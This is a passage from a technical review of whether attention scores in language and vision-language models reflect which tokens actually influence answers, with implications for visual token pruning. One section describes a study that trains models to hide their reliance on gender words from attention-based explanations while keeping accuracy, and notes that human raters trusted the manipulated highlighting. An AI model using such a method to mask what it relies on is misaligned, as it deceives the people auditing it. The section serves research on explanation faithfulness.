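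The same confusion easily arises with images. Suppose a model is asked what a shop sign says, and its attention scores are highest on the lettering. The attention map looks right because a person would look there too, but the model might have guessed the word from the goods in the window. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement or human-labelled answers to evaluate faithfulness.

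A more recent measurement supports treating the two as distinct. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared how well explanations matched the words people had marked as important with how well the same words preserved the model's prediction. The correlation was below 0.04 in three language models, though with about 400 examples per model, the study could have missed a weak relationship.

Pruning doesn't require plausibility, since nobody has to find the remaining tokens convincing. It also requires less faithfulness than an explanation does. A judge needs to know why the model made its forecast, while a pruning method only has to score the right tokens above the cutoff. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable and that researchers should ask when a method is faithful enough to be useful.

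They also point out that heat maps rely on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently. This assumption fails when two patches contain the same lettering. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how to check faithfulness in general as an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

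### Erasing words in order of attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim than Jain and Wallace did. They asked whether attention identifies the important vectors among those entering the attention layer, rather than the important words in the original text. They set the attention weights of some vectors to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 again, and checked whether the classification changed. The remaining vectors kept any information they had already absorbed from the words at the zeroed positions, much as the remaining tokens do when FastV drops visual tokens after layer 2.

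They used four datasets with five or ten classes. In one set of models, which divide attention among the sentences of a document, they erased either the sentence with the highest weight or one chosen at random. In 8% to 12% of documents, erasing the top sentence changed the classification and erasing the random one did not. The reverse was much rarer. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither erasure changed the classification, even though the documents typically had only a few sentences.

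Serrano and Smith then erased vectors in order, starting from the top of the ranking, until the classification changed. A good ranking should require few erasures. Ranking by attention usually required fewer than a random order but more than ranking by gradient, meaning how fast the score of the chosen class changes with each attention weight. In every model with an encoder that mixes information between words, documents where the gradient ranking required fewer erasures outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's finding that attention is more informative when each vector still represents a single word.

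These results have limited bearing on pruning, because erasure from the top tests whether the highly ranked items are necessary, whereas pruning removes items from the bottom and tests whether the remaining ones are sufficient. Suppose three sentences of a question each make it obvious that the topic is sport. A ranking that puts all three at the top does badly in the erasure test if the classification doesn't change until the last of them is removed. The same ranking works for pruning, since keeping any one of them is enough.

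### Training a model to hide what it uses

The misleading model of Wiegreffe and Pinter had attention that differed from the original in any way it could. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, had a more specific aim. They wanted models that use particular words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the training objective,

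$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in I} \alpha_t\Big),$$

where $I$ is the set of words to hide. If those words receive 90% of the attention, the penalty is about $2.3\lambda$. At 1% it is about $0.01\lambda$.

Pruthi and colleagues trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data arranged so that gender was a strong clue. An ordinary BiLSTM gave 50% of its attention to words such as "she" and "Mr." and was right 96.4% of the time. Training with the penalty cut that share to 0.08% without changing the accuracy. A model given biographies without the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the model trained with the penalty must still have been using them.

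Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students predictions with the attention highlighted. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention, and none when they saw manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated highlighting almost as trustworthy as the original, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4, even though it did not faithfully show what the model relied on.

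The method also worked on BERT, a transformer with 12 attention layers. Each input combined a film review with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the task was to say whether the review was positive. The penalty cut the average attention that the class token gave the review from 59% to less than 0.001%, while accuracy fell from 90.8% to 90.6%. A model without access to the review did no better than chance. Pruthi and colleagues blocked attention between the review and the other sentence, so the model couldn't copy information from the review into that sentence.

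Models got around the penalty in different ways. In a task that depended on pronouns, the BiLSTM passed the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer, so accuracy stayed above 99% when Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to zero. A simpler model, which couldn't move information between words, instead made the pronouns' vectors much longer to compensate for their tiny attention weights. Zeroing those weights cut accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. Pruning the low-attention tokens at that layer would therefore have been safe in the BiLSTM but not in the simpler model.

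These results show that an accurate model can still have misleading attention, but not that this happens under ordinary training, which includes no such penalty. Someone who trains or fine-tunes a vision-language model could try the same method on its visual tokens, but an attacker who can only edit images would need a different one.

### What carries over to vision-language models

The concern about mixed vectors also applies to vision-language models, and is probably greater there. A BiLSTM with attention mixes information between words once, before the attention layer, while a vision-language model mixes it in the vision encoder and again in every decoder layer. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) raises the same doubt about whether vectors in the later layers of text transformers still represent individual words.

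We learn little about either kind of model from the existence of alternative weights. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each head outputs 128 numbers, so the weights one query gives to 576 visual tokens could change in more than 400 independent directions without changing that head's output. This would be true even if the attention were perfectly informative.

The low correlations found in text models can't be assumed to hold for vision-language models. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the dispute and lists the models each study used, many of which were recurrent text classifiers. It also describes work by Vashishth and colleagues, who found that the effect of changing attention weights depends on the task. The change often has little effect when a model reads a single text, but it considerably harms performance when the model relates one text to another, as in translation,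 or is built from self-attention. A vision-language model relates a question to an image and uses self-attention throughout, so on this evidence its attention weights should matter more than those of a recurrent film-review classifier.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, measured how much information each vector entering the attention layer carries about the model's output. Vectors with higher attention tended to carry more, but the order became unreliable when the weights were close together. This is another reason for caution with vision-language models, where hundreds of visual tokens share a small part of the attention and many weights near the cutoff will be close. Wen and colleagues also found that scaled dot-product attention, which LLaVA's decoder uses, tracked this information less well than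 an older additive kind, although Jain and Wallace had seen little difference between the two.

Basu and Chakraborty ran the closest recent counterpart to pruning in text. In seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, they kept the 20% of input tokens ranked highest by attention or by gradient, deleted the rest, and compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. Selection by attention beat more than half of the random selections in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Selection by gradient did so in only 14, so the advantage that gradients had in Serrano and Smith's recurrent models didn't reappear.

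The result could depend on how they removed the tokens. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, attention in a Llama 3.2 model beat 86% of the random selections when they deleted the other tokens, but only 43% when they replaced them with words from other examples. For a Qwen model on the same test, the figure was about 77% with either method. Using only one removal method may therefore make attention look much better or worse than it is, and whether a visual token is deleted or blanked could have a similar effect.

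Like Jain and Wallace, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention inside a running model. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, they made several transformer language models attend more to punctuation and to words such as "of" and "the". Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but the models' predictions improved little or not at all, even though other experiments in the paper suggested that the tokens help. However, they checked the increase only at a distance of five tokens, and many of the null results concern longer distances. They see their findings as a warning for methods that use attention to decide which text tokens to keep in memory.

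In vision-language models, the evidence is mixed. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) examines models that generate a few internal "latent" steps before answering. The experiment removed these steps and changed only how the model's attention was distributed across the image while it answered, keeping the total attention to the image constant. This recovered some of the answers lost by removing the steps. But focusing attention on the locations the model had attended to during the latent steps worked no detectably better than focusing it equally tightly on random locations. In this experiment, the concentration of the attention seems to have mattered more than which patches received it.

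*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports a clearer effect in LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma 3, using images that contradict facts the models have learned. Changing the final text token's attention in selected heads shifted the answers towards those facts or towards the image, and one of these shifts reduced factual accuracy to 16%. The same change in 100 randomly chosen heads made little difference. Attention from the final text token can therefore strongly affect the answer, but the usual score averages over all heads in a layer, including those where changing the attention would hardly matter.

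## Why a large weight need not mean a large influence

In an attention head, the weights set how much of each token's value vector enters the output, but the value vectors also differ from one another. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ as it enters the layer and $f(x_j)$ is its value vector after the head's final matrix multiplication. Token $j$ contributes the whole product $a_{ij} f(x_j)$, so they measure its contribution by the length of that product instead of by the weight alone.

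### The length and direction of a contribution

Suppose a head gives a patch of sky a weight of 0.6 and a patch of lettering a weight of 0.1. If the sky's transformed vector has length 0.1 and the lettering's has length 2, the sky contributes 0.06 and the lettering 0.2. The lettering therefore contributes more than three times as much as the sky, even though its weight is only a sixth as large.

In BERT, the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, often receives very large weights. Larger weights on this token go with shorter vectors (rank correlation -0.69), so the two tend to offset each other. Attention sinks in vision-language models are similar, since *VisiPruner* (2025) reports that their value vectors are unusually short. For ordinary words in BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found almost no correlation between weight and length. Lengths within a head typically varied by about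 22% around their mean, which is too little to offset a tenfold difference in weight but enough to reorder tokens near a pruning cutoff.

In the vision-language models that *Focus Matters* (2026) examines, low-weight tokens affected the attention output out of proportion to their small share of attention, though they did not dominate it. PACT, the method of Dhouib and colleagues, partly allows for this by multiplying an attention-like score by the length of the token's vector. However, it uses the length before the value transformation, and the transformation can make a long vector short.

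Contribution and influence also differ within a single head, because the weights must add up to 1. Deleting token $j$ raises all the other weights, and the output changes by

$$\frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{ij}}\,\big(y_i - f(x_j)\big).$$

Deleting a token has little effect on an attention head's output if the token's value vector is close to that output, even if its weight is large. Deleting a token with a near-zero value vector scales up the other tokens' contributions, by a factor of 2.5 if the deleted token's weight was 0.6. Visual tokens rarely have such large weights. In one example from *VisiPruner*, the visual sinks together held only about 5% of the attention, and when they were removed, nearly all of it moved to sinks in the system prompt.

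The direction of a contribution matters too. If the answer depends on how far $y_i$ extends along some direction $w$, token $j$ adds $a_{ij}\, w \cdot f(x_j)$. If the lettering's contribution of 0.2 is perpendicular to $w$ and the sky's 0.06 is parallel to it, the lettering adds nothing and the sky's contribution counts in full. A contribution can also point the opposite way and make the answer less likely. An attention weight is always positive, so it doesn't show whether a token counts for or against the answer.

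### Same weights, different sensitivity

The proof by Zheng and colleagues that identical attention weights can go with different sensitivity to a token relies on direction. Their two small networks, A and B, each have one attention head and an output

$$F = \log \sigma\Big(c + w \cdot \sum_{j=1}^{L} a_j x_j\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability, $L$ is the number of tokens and $c$ is a constant large enough that both networks predict the same word. The proof has four steps:

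1. Set all queries and keys to zero in both networks. Every token then has the same weight, $1/L$.
2. Pick a visual token $v$ that isn't zero. In network A, choose $w$ perpendicular to $v$. In network B, choose $w = v/\lVert v\rVert^2$, so that $w \cdot v = 1$.
3. Replace $v$ with the zero vector. The weights stay at $1/L$, since they don't depend on the tokens.
4. In network A, the number inside $\sigma$ stays the same, and so does the output. In network B, that number falls by $1/L$, and the output falls with it.

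With five tokens and a starting value of 2 inside $\sigma$, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.86 in network B and doesn't change in network A.

The proof applies to more than attention weights. The two networks also have identical value vectors, so the length of $a_j f(x_j)$ is the same in both, as is any score that leaves out $w$.

The theorem shows only that attention is insufficient in principle, which is all Zheng and colleagues claim for it. The attention weights in its two networks contain no information about the tokens, by design. Training a real model adjusts the queries, keys, values and output layer together, which could align attention weights with influence. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, Zheng and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.25 between attention weights and influence.

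### Different weights, same output

Conversely, different weights can give the same output, a problem familiar from the dispute over text models. If three tokens have the one-number values 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, as do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. They prove that the weights are generally not identifiable when the number of tokens exceeds the length of the value vectors by more than one.

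Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the weights that cancels out, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, whose heads have 64 dimensions, effective attention is identical to ordinary attention for sequences of fewer than 64 tokens. The correlation between the two falls as sequences get longer. Effective attention also lacks the peak on the separator token that ordinary attention shows in the middle layers.

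The later paper *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) narrows the definition by counting alternative weights only if the head could compute them itself, which rules out some of them. Effective attention can include negative weights and need not sum to 1, so *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version that preserves the output and keeps the sum at 1.

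This is at most a weak objection to pruning by attention. The alternative weights leave the output unchanged because increases for some tokens exactly offset decreases for others. Deleting a token instead removes its weight and scales up the rest by a common factor, which usually changes the output.

### Averaging over heads

The usual attention score averages weights over heads, but the model adds up vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure a token's contribution to a whole layer as

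$$\Big\lVert \sum_h a^{(h)}_{ij} f^{(h)}(x_j) \Big\rVert,$$

summing the heads' vectors before taking the length. Suppose two heads each give token A a weight of 0.3, but their transformed vectors for it are equally long and point in opposite directions. They cancel, and token A contributes nothing. If both heads give token B a weight of 0.1 and have the same vector of length 1 for it, B contributes 0.2. The average score still puts A well ahead, at 0.3 against 0.1.

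Heads also differ in how much they matter to the answer. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, studied ten models that had to name the main object in a photograph. They cut off many groups of heads from the image and fitted a linear model to predict the answer's score based on which heads remained. A head's contribution did not correlate significantly with how much attention it gave the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers gave the image a lot of attention but contributed little, which is a concern for FastV because it ranks tokens in an early layer.

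### Influence through other tokens

Altering one visual token can change the vectors of all the tokens after it. To a first approximation, Zheng and colleagues write the resulting change in the output as

$$\Delta F \approx \sum_k \nabla_{h_k} F \cdot \Delta h_k,$$

where $h_k$ is the vector of token $k$ at a given layer, $\Delta h_k$ is the change in it, and the gradient gives the output's sensitivity to that change. The sum includes other patches and the words of the question. Attention from the final text token to the altered patch measures only the direct connection between those two positions.

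The final position's direct attention to the image is sometimes unimportant. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens in LLaVA models, nine layers at a time, and measured the probability of the correct answer. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking attention from the final position to the image made little difference for most of the six question types they tested. Blocking attention from the question's tokens to the image in the lowest layers cut the probability by about 60% on average. The final position obtained the visual information later, in the middle layers, from the question's tokens.

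Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, found a similar route in larger and newer models. They used pairs of images that differed only in one small region, which made a requested action either safe or unsafe, and copied vectors from the safe run into the unsafe run. This restored the "safe" verdict when they copied the edited region's vectors in early layers, the vectors of the text after the image in middle layers, and the final token's vector in later layers. When models overlooked a hazard they could detect, strengthening attention from the text after the image to selected visual tokens corrected 32 of 59 errors, so the original attention weights on tokens that mattered had apparently been too low.

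Longer answers can also depend on this indirect route. In *What's in the Image?* (2024), a model could still describe the main objects and some of their spatial relationships when the words it generated had no direct access to the image. It could not give meaningful descriptions when the prompt's text tokens were blocked from the image instead.

But the route that visual information takes depends on the task. When Kim and colleagues asked for the main object, almost no visual information went through the words of the question. Most went directly to the final token and to the label just before it that marks the model's turn to answer. Attention from the final text token should therefore be more informative for naming an object than for questions about how several things relate. It could still rank patches correctly for those questions if the final token happens to attend most to the same patches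 as the question's tokens do.

### Later readings of the image

A token with a low score in one layer may receive much more attention in a later one. Zhang and colleagues found that information moves from the image to the question tokens in two stages. In the lowest layers, it is mainly general information from patches outside the objects that the question mentions. Around layer 10 of 40, it is information about those objects. A pruning method that ranks patches at layer 2 does so before the second stage, so it can discard a patch that the model would have used later.

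In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026), removing all visual tokens after a given layer reduced performance more when the layer was earlier. Multi-token answers suffered much more than single-token answers. *SAFE-Pruner* (2026) reports that in models that control robots, pruning by early attention discards core tokens, and that the losses rise sharply when few tokens remain.

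### Mixed positions and attention rollout

An attention map also doesn't show how information mixes between positions. Brunner and colleagues estimated this mixing in BERT from the gradients of each vector with respect to the original words. The word at a vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector's total sensitivity after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. Even so, a learned linear transformation could match 93% of the final vectors to the right words. An image patch's vector could likewise remain recognisable while most of the information it passes on comes from other patches.

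Useful information can end up in unexpected tokens. Kim and colleagues found that some background tokens helped LLaVA name the main object, possibly because the vision encoder stores information about the whole image in them. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) reports that useful image features gather in a few sink tokens at fixed positions, and that a text token then retrieves them from there. So when a model attends strongly to a patch of empty background, it may still be using the image well, and we may be misreading the attention map.

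Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, try to trace attention back to the original tokens. Their method, attention rollout, first averages the weights over heads in each layer to get a table $W$. Because a transformer adds the attention output to each token's existing vector, they mix this table equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for every token keeping its own information:

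$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}W + \tfrac{1}{2}I.$$

They then multiply the tables of successive layers. For example, suppose patch Q has an attention weight of 0.8 on patch P in layer 1. In layer 2, the final text token has a weight of 0.8 on Q and zero on P. Halving the weights gives 0.4 for each step, so rollout assigns P a share of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, even though the final token never attends to P directly. If the rest of Q's attention in layer 1 is on itself, Q's share is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

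Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They compared the class token's attention to each word with the effect of blanking that word. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for ordinary attention and 0.71 for rollout. For ordinary attention, it was 0.69 in the first layer, where vectors had mixed least, and 0.10 in the second. Rollout's advantage was much smaller in a pretrained model that classified the sentiment of sentences, where the correlation with gradients was only 0.09 for ordinary attention and 0.13 for rollout.

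These models had no causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout would favour early tokens in a decoder. *AtMan* (2023) reports that in a decoder that processes images, rollout instead produced large artefacts at the last two image patches. Rollout also ignores the lengths and directions of value vectors, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that its estimates don't depend on which answer scores highest. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information under simplifying assumptions, not as the exact path information takes through the model.

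### Redundant tokens

Even a perfect measure of each token's contribution would not always match the effect of removing that token. Suppose two patches both show the number on a bus, and each receives an attention weight of 0.2. The model gives the right number with probability 0.9 if at least one of the patches is present and 0.1 if both are missing. Removing either patch alone changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.8, so the model needs at least one of them.

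One can instead average the effects of removing one patch with the other present and with it absent. The effect is 0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so each patch gets 0.4. Kim and colleagues used a similar approach for visual tokens. Information about an object is spread over several tokens, so blocking one at a time may miss it. They therefore removed many different groups of tokens and fitted a linear model to the results.

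Measured this way, a token's contribution in LLaVA-1.5-7B correlated with its attention at 0.70. This is considerably higher than the theoretical objections might suggest, so some of the disagreement between attention and influence may come from removing tokens one at a time. However, the task was only to name the main object, and Kim and colleagues used a weighted attention map instead of the plain average common in pruning. The tokens that contributed most usually had high attention, but many tokens with high attention contributed little.

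## Tests that compare attention scores with the effect of removing tokens

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kim and colleagues removed visual tokens in groups and found a correlation of 0.70 between attention and the tokens' contributions. Zheng and colleagues blanked tokens one at a time in the same model and found a correlation of 0.25 between attention and the tokens' influence. The 0.70 figure would justify a good deal of pruning by attention, but 0.25 would justify very little. The correlation depends heavily on how the experimenters removed the tokens and which attention scores they tested.

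### Blanking one token at a time

Zheng and colleagues used 200 questions from VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs. For each question they took four steps:

1. They took CAPruner's early guess at the next word, read off at layer 9, as the target.
2. They sampled 32 of the 576 visual tokens.
3. They replaced one of the 32 with a zero vector, ran the whole model, and recorded how much the log-probability of the target word changed. They then did the same for each of the other 31.
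4. They ranked the 32 tokens by the size of this change and compared the result with the ranking by each score.

They also counted how many of the eight most influential tokens were in each score's top eight. Picking eight tokens at random would find two of them on average, or 25%.

| Score | Rank correlation with influence | Share of top eight found |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the text | 0.25 | 40.4% |
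| First-order estimate from the gradient at layer 9 | 0.43 | 54.2% |
| ZOO-Prune's sensitivity | 0.57 | 64.8% |
| CAPruner's gradient score, before correction | 0.59 | 67.5% |
| CAPruner's gradient score, after correction | 0.67 | 73.9% |
| Exact effect of blanking, measured at layer 9 | 0.71 | 77.5% |
| Gradient through the whole model | 0.76 | 81.8% |

Attention found about three of the eight. The methods in the last two rows need too much computation to be used for pruning, but they give a realistic upper limit. Even blanking each token and measuring the effect at layer 9 would reach only 0.71, because the later layers change how much each token matters. Attention's 0.25 is therefore best compared with about 0.7, and it is still low by that standard.

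The attention score in this test is the average over all the text tokens. Zheng and colleagues describe it as FastV's measure, although FastV's released code uses only the final text token. They don't say which layer the scores come from, but it may be layer 8, where CAPruner first prunes. The result may not hold for scores from the final text token alone or from a layer in the middle of the decoder.

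The choice of target word also complicates the test. The target was the model's guess at layer 9, which matched its final prediction in 64% of the examples. In the other 36%, the test measured influence on a word the model would not have produced. When Zheng and colleagues used the final prediction as the target instead, the correlation for CAPruner's corrected score fell from 0.67 to 0.63, but they don't report the equivalent correlation for attention.

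ZOO-Prune's score predicted influence far better than attention from the text did. This is surprising because ZOO-Prune computes its score before the question enters the model, so the score can't reflect which patches the question is about. Perhaps the effect of blanking a token depends largely on how much its vector stands out, whatever the question. The gradient scores fit this explanation. The first-order estimate should be the better approximation because it lets positive and negative effects cancel, but it did worse than CAPruner's score, which ignores the signs and adds up the sizes. If this explanation is right, the test's measure of influence partly reflects how badly a zero vector disrupts the model at that position.

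### Questions about several images

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *RI-Prune*, tested attention on questions that involve several images. They used two probes, one that restores a single token to an otherwise blank input and one that blanks a single token in the full input:

$$I_{\text{in}}(k) = \ell(\{k\}) - \ell(\varnothing), \qquad I_{\text{del}}(k) = \ell(V) - \ell(V \setminus \{k\}).$$

Here $\ell(S)$ is the model's raw score for the correct multiple-choice option when the tokens in $S$ keep their vectors and all other tokens' vectors are set to zero. Each pruning method's result is the sum of these values over the tokens it kept, minus the sum over a random selection of the same size.

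When only 4.6% of tokens were kept, those chosen by attention did only slightly better than random ones on both benchmarks. This was true of FastV and of VisionZip, which uses attention within the vision encoder. Lee and colleagues' method, which uses no attention, did clearly better, especially on the restoring probe. It combines a token's similarity to the question, its similarity to content in the other images, and how well it represents a distinctive part of its own image.

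Each of the two probes misses a kind of reliance that the other detects. In the earlier bus example, two patches each show the whole number, and the model reads it correctly with probability 0.9 if it has at least one of them and 0.1 if it has neither. Suppose each patch in another picture shows only one of the number's two digits, so the model needs both. For simplicity, the table gives changes in probability instead of raw scores.

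| | Restoring one patch | Blanking one patch | Blanking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each patch shows the whole number | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Each patch shows one digit | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Questions that compare images often resemble the second row. If the question is which of two buses has the higher number, a patch from one bus helps little when everything else is blank. *CircuitProbe* (2025) reports something similar in video models, where the tokens of the relevant object were necessary but not sufficient, because the model first had to read the surrounding context. Adding up values over a set doesn't solve the problem, because a hundred patches that repeat the same evidence can get a high total on the restoring probe even though one of them would be enough.

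Both probes also score patches against the correct answer, even when the model would have given a different one, so a patch that misleads the model gets a negative value although the model relies on it. The probes therefore come closer to measuring how useful a patch is than how much it influences the model.

Attention scores do somewhat better when judged by accuracy after pruning. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 63.1 on four multi-image benchmarks with all its tokens. With 4.6% of them, it averaged 40.1 with random selection, 44.9 with FastV, 46.8 with VisionZip and 50.7 with RI-Prune. FastV and VisionZip, which use attention scores, thus gained roughly half as much over random selection as RI-Prune did.

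Lee and colleagues found that the first and last images receive more attention than those in the middle. Attention is also spread more evenly across the images as their number grows, which makes the scores less useful for identifying which image matters. In one of their examples, the model has to explain a comic strip about a princess and a poisonous toad. Most of the other pruning methods kept the important parts of the first picture but lost the evidence in the second that the princess had been poisoned.

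Some of this comes from how the token budget is divided between images, which can be fixed without a better way of scoring tokens. RI-Prune averaged 48.8 when it selected tokens from all the images together and 50.7 when each image had an equal quota. FastV has no such quotas, and adding them might close part of its gap to RI-Prune.

Existing pruning methods also retained 82.2% accuracy on average on single-image benchmarks but only 69.1% on multi-image ones. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that attention transfers poorly to several images. This is weak evidence, since multi-image questions may need more tokens. DivPrune, which doesn't use attention, also lost almost a quarter of full-token performance on the multi-image benchmarks at the 4.6% rate.

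### A few critical tokens

*VisiPruner* presents evidence that the model relies on a handful of visual tokens in the middle layers, and that some of them don't receive high attention scores. The scores are still useful in those layers, since masking the most attended tokens hurts accuracy and masking the least attended does not. But some of the most attended tokens are attention sinks.

The method finds the critical tokens by removing one visual token at a time from the final text token's attention at a given layer and recalculating the attention output. It selects the first layer where removing some token noticeably changes the direction of this output (a cosine similarity below 0.995). At that layer, it drops every visual token whose removal moves the output by a distance of less than 0.2. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this left an average of 10.3 of the 576 tokens, and the score on GQA, a benchmark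 of questions about objects and their relations, fell by only 0.7 points.

This measure is narrower than influence on the answer. The formula in *VisiPruner* sets one weight to zero and leaves the others as they were, so for a single head the change in the output is

$$o_i - o_i' = a_{ij} v_j .$$

The distance is the length of the weighted value vector. Like the similar measure from Kobayashi and colleagues, it doesn't show whether the contribution affects the answer.

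The comparison with attention keeps the ten most attended visual tokens at layer 16. TextVQA contains questions about text in images, and MM-Vet requires longer answers.

| Tokens kept | GQA | TextVQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.0 | 58.2 | 31.2 |
| Ten, by attention from the final text token | 60.3 | 57.1 | 25.4 |
| Ten, by attention from the instruction | 58.0 | 55.6 | 23.8 |
| Ten, by attention from other visual tokens | 55.2 | 52.0 | 20.9 |
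| About ten, by the method in *VisiPruner* | 61.3 | 57.8 | 31.9 |

On the two benchmarks with short answers, attention from the final text token did nearly as well as the new measure. With fewer than 2% of the visual tokens left, the model lost less than two points. The tokens that attention missed seem to have mattered mainly for longer answers, where the difference was 6.5 points. The comparison isn't quite even, because the method in *VisiPruner* chooses the layer and number of tokens for each input, while the attention method always selects ten tokens at layer 16.

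Attention from the final text token also performed better than attention averaged over the instruction on all three benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues tested an average over text tokens, so their 0.25 may underestimate how well the most common score can perform.

Their random samples may also miss the tokens that matter most. If only about ten of 576 tokens are critical, 56% of random 32-token samples will contain none of them. Much of the test then concerns the order of tokens that hardly matter. That order is relevant to a method that keeps half the tokens, but much less so to one that keeps a few dozen.

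### Removing many tokens at once

Attention scores seem considerably more reliable when experimenters remove whole groups of tokens. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) blocked the text in LLaVA-1.5-7B from attending to selected visual tokens. Performance stayed stable when the 90% with the lowest attention were blocked, but blocking the 10% with the highest attention cut performance on TextVQA by more than half. However, other visual tokens could still attend to the blocked ones, so the low-scoring tokens may have contributed indirectly.

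Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, masked the 30% of patches with the highest attention scores in three families of models, and accuracy fell by 8.2 to 11.3 points. That drop alone doesn't show that the attention ranking is good, because masking a random 30% of an image also lowers accuracy somewhat. They also found practically no correlation (0.001) between how sharply a model concentrated its attention and whether its answer was right, and a model can concentrate its attention on the wrong patches.

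Removing tokens with similar attention scores can affect a model's performance by different amounts. *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (2026) made small changes to images that preserved their meaning, such as adding slight noise, resizing them or changing the padding colour. In a sports picture, attention to the players, ball and banners stayed high across these changes, while attention to less informative areas varied between high and low. Among tokens with about the same average attention, removing those with unstable scores harmed performance less than removing those with stable scores. When few tokens were kept, removing unstable tokens even worked better than removing those with the least attention. A single attention score is therefore quite noisy. Averaging scores over slightly altered copies of the image might reduce this noise, but would require more runs.

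Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, showed LLaVA-1.5-7B the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. When they applied the model's output stage directly to the visual tokens, some patches gave the word "bird" and others "rabbit". Zeroing the patches for one animal reduced the probability of that animal's name to almost zero. These patches overlapped with the regions that the most relevant attention heads attended to.

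Takatsuki and colleagues then replaced single tokens in the ambiguous picture with tokens from a picture of a duck and a rabbit side by side. A few of these replacements made the model more likely both to count two objects and to continue its answer with "and". These were mostly at different positions from the patches linked to naming the animals, so which tokens matter depends on what one measures about the answer. The overlap with attention was also judged by eye from selected heads, so it is weak evidence about the average over all the heads in a layer.

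Looking at which parts of an image a score highlights is a poor way to test whether the model relies on them. Zheng and colleagues introduce their method with a picture of a car near a beach and a question about the car's colour. The score they criticise highlights the beach and the sky, and theirs highlights the car. The example is persuasive only if the model gets the colour from the patches that show the car. *Where To Look?* (2026) found that visual tokens with a strong effect on the output often lay outside the object in question. A patch of beach could in principle be one of them, and the only way to find out is to remove it and check whether the output changes.

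Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also blocked attention to test whether visual information reaches the answer through the text after the image. When they prevented the final token from attending to any visual token in any layer, the model kept at least 92% of the difference between its verdicts on safe and unsafe versions of the same picture. When they instead prevented the text after the image from attending to the visual tokens over a range of layers, the model kept only 24% to 56%. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports that in models that process video and sound, the final token attends mostly to text. In the late layers, sinks receive most of the attention that goes to the video, and no audio-visual information reaches the answer through those layers.

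### How far to trust ablation

All these tests use the effect of removing a token as the standard for judging attention scores, but that effect is itself a flawed measure of how much the model relies on the token.

Pruning deletes tokens rather than blanking them. Zheng and colleagues did both to the same tokens and found a rank correlation of 0.82 between the effects. That is well short of perfect agreement, but high enough that the choice between blanking and deletion can't explain most of attention's shortfall. CAPruner's corrected score had a correlation of 0.63 with the effect of deletion and 0.67 with the effect of blanking.

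A token set to zero is also no longer zero after the first layer. In a decoder like LLaVA-1.5's, a zero vector has a zero query, so its product with every key is zero and the softmax spreads the token's attention equally over itself and all earlier tokens. The token then holds a blend of those earlier tokens. Later tokens can attend to this blend, which the model would never encounter in normal use. For this reason, Kim and colleagues use average values instead of zeros.

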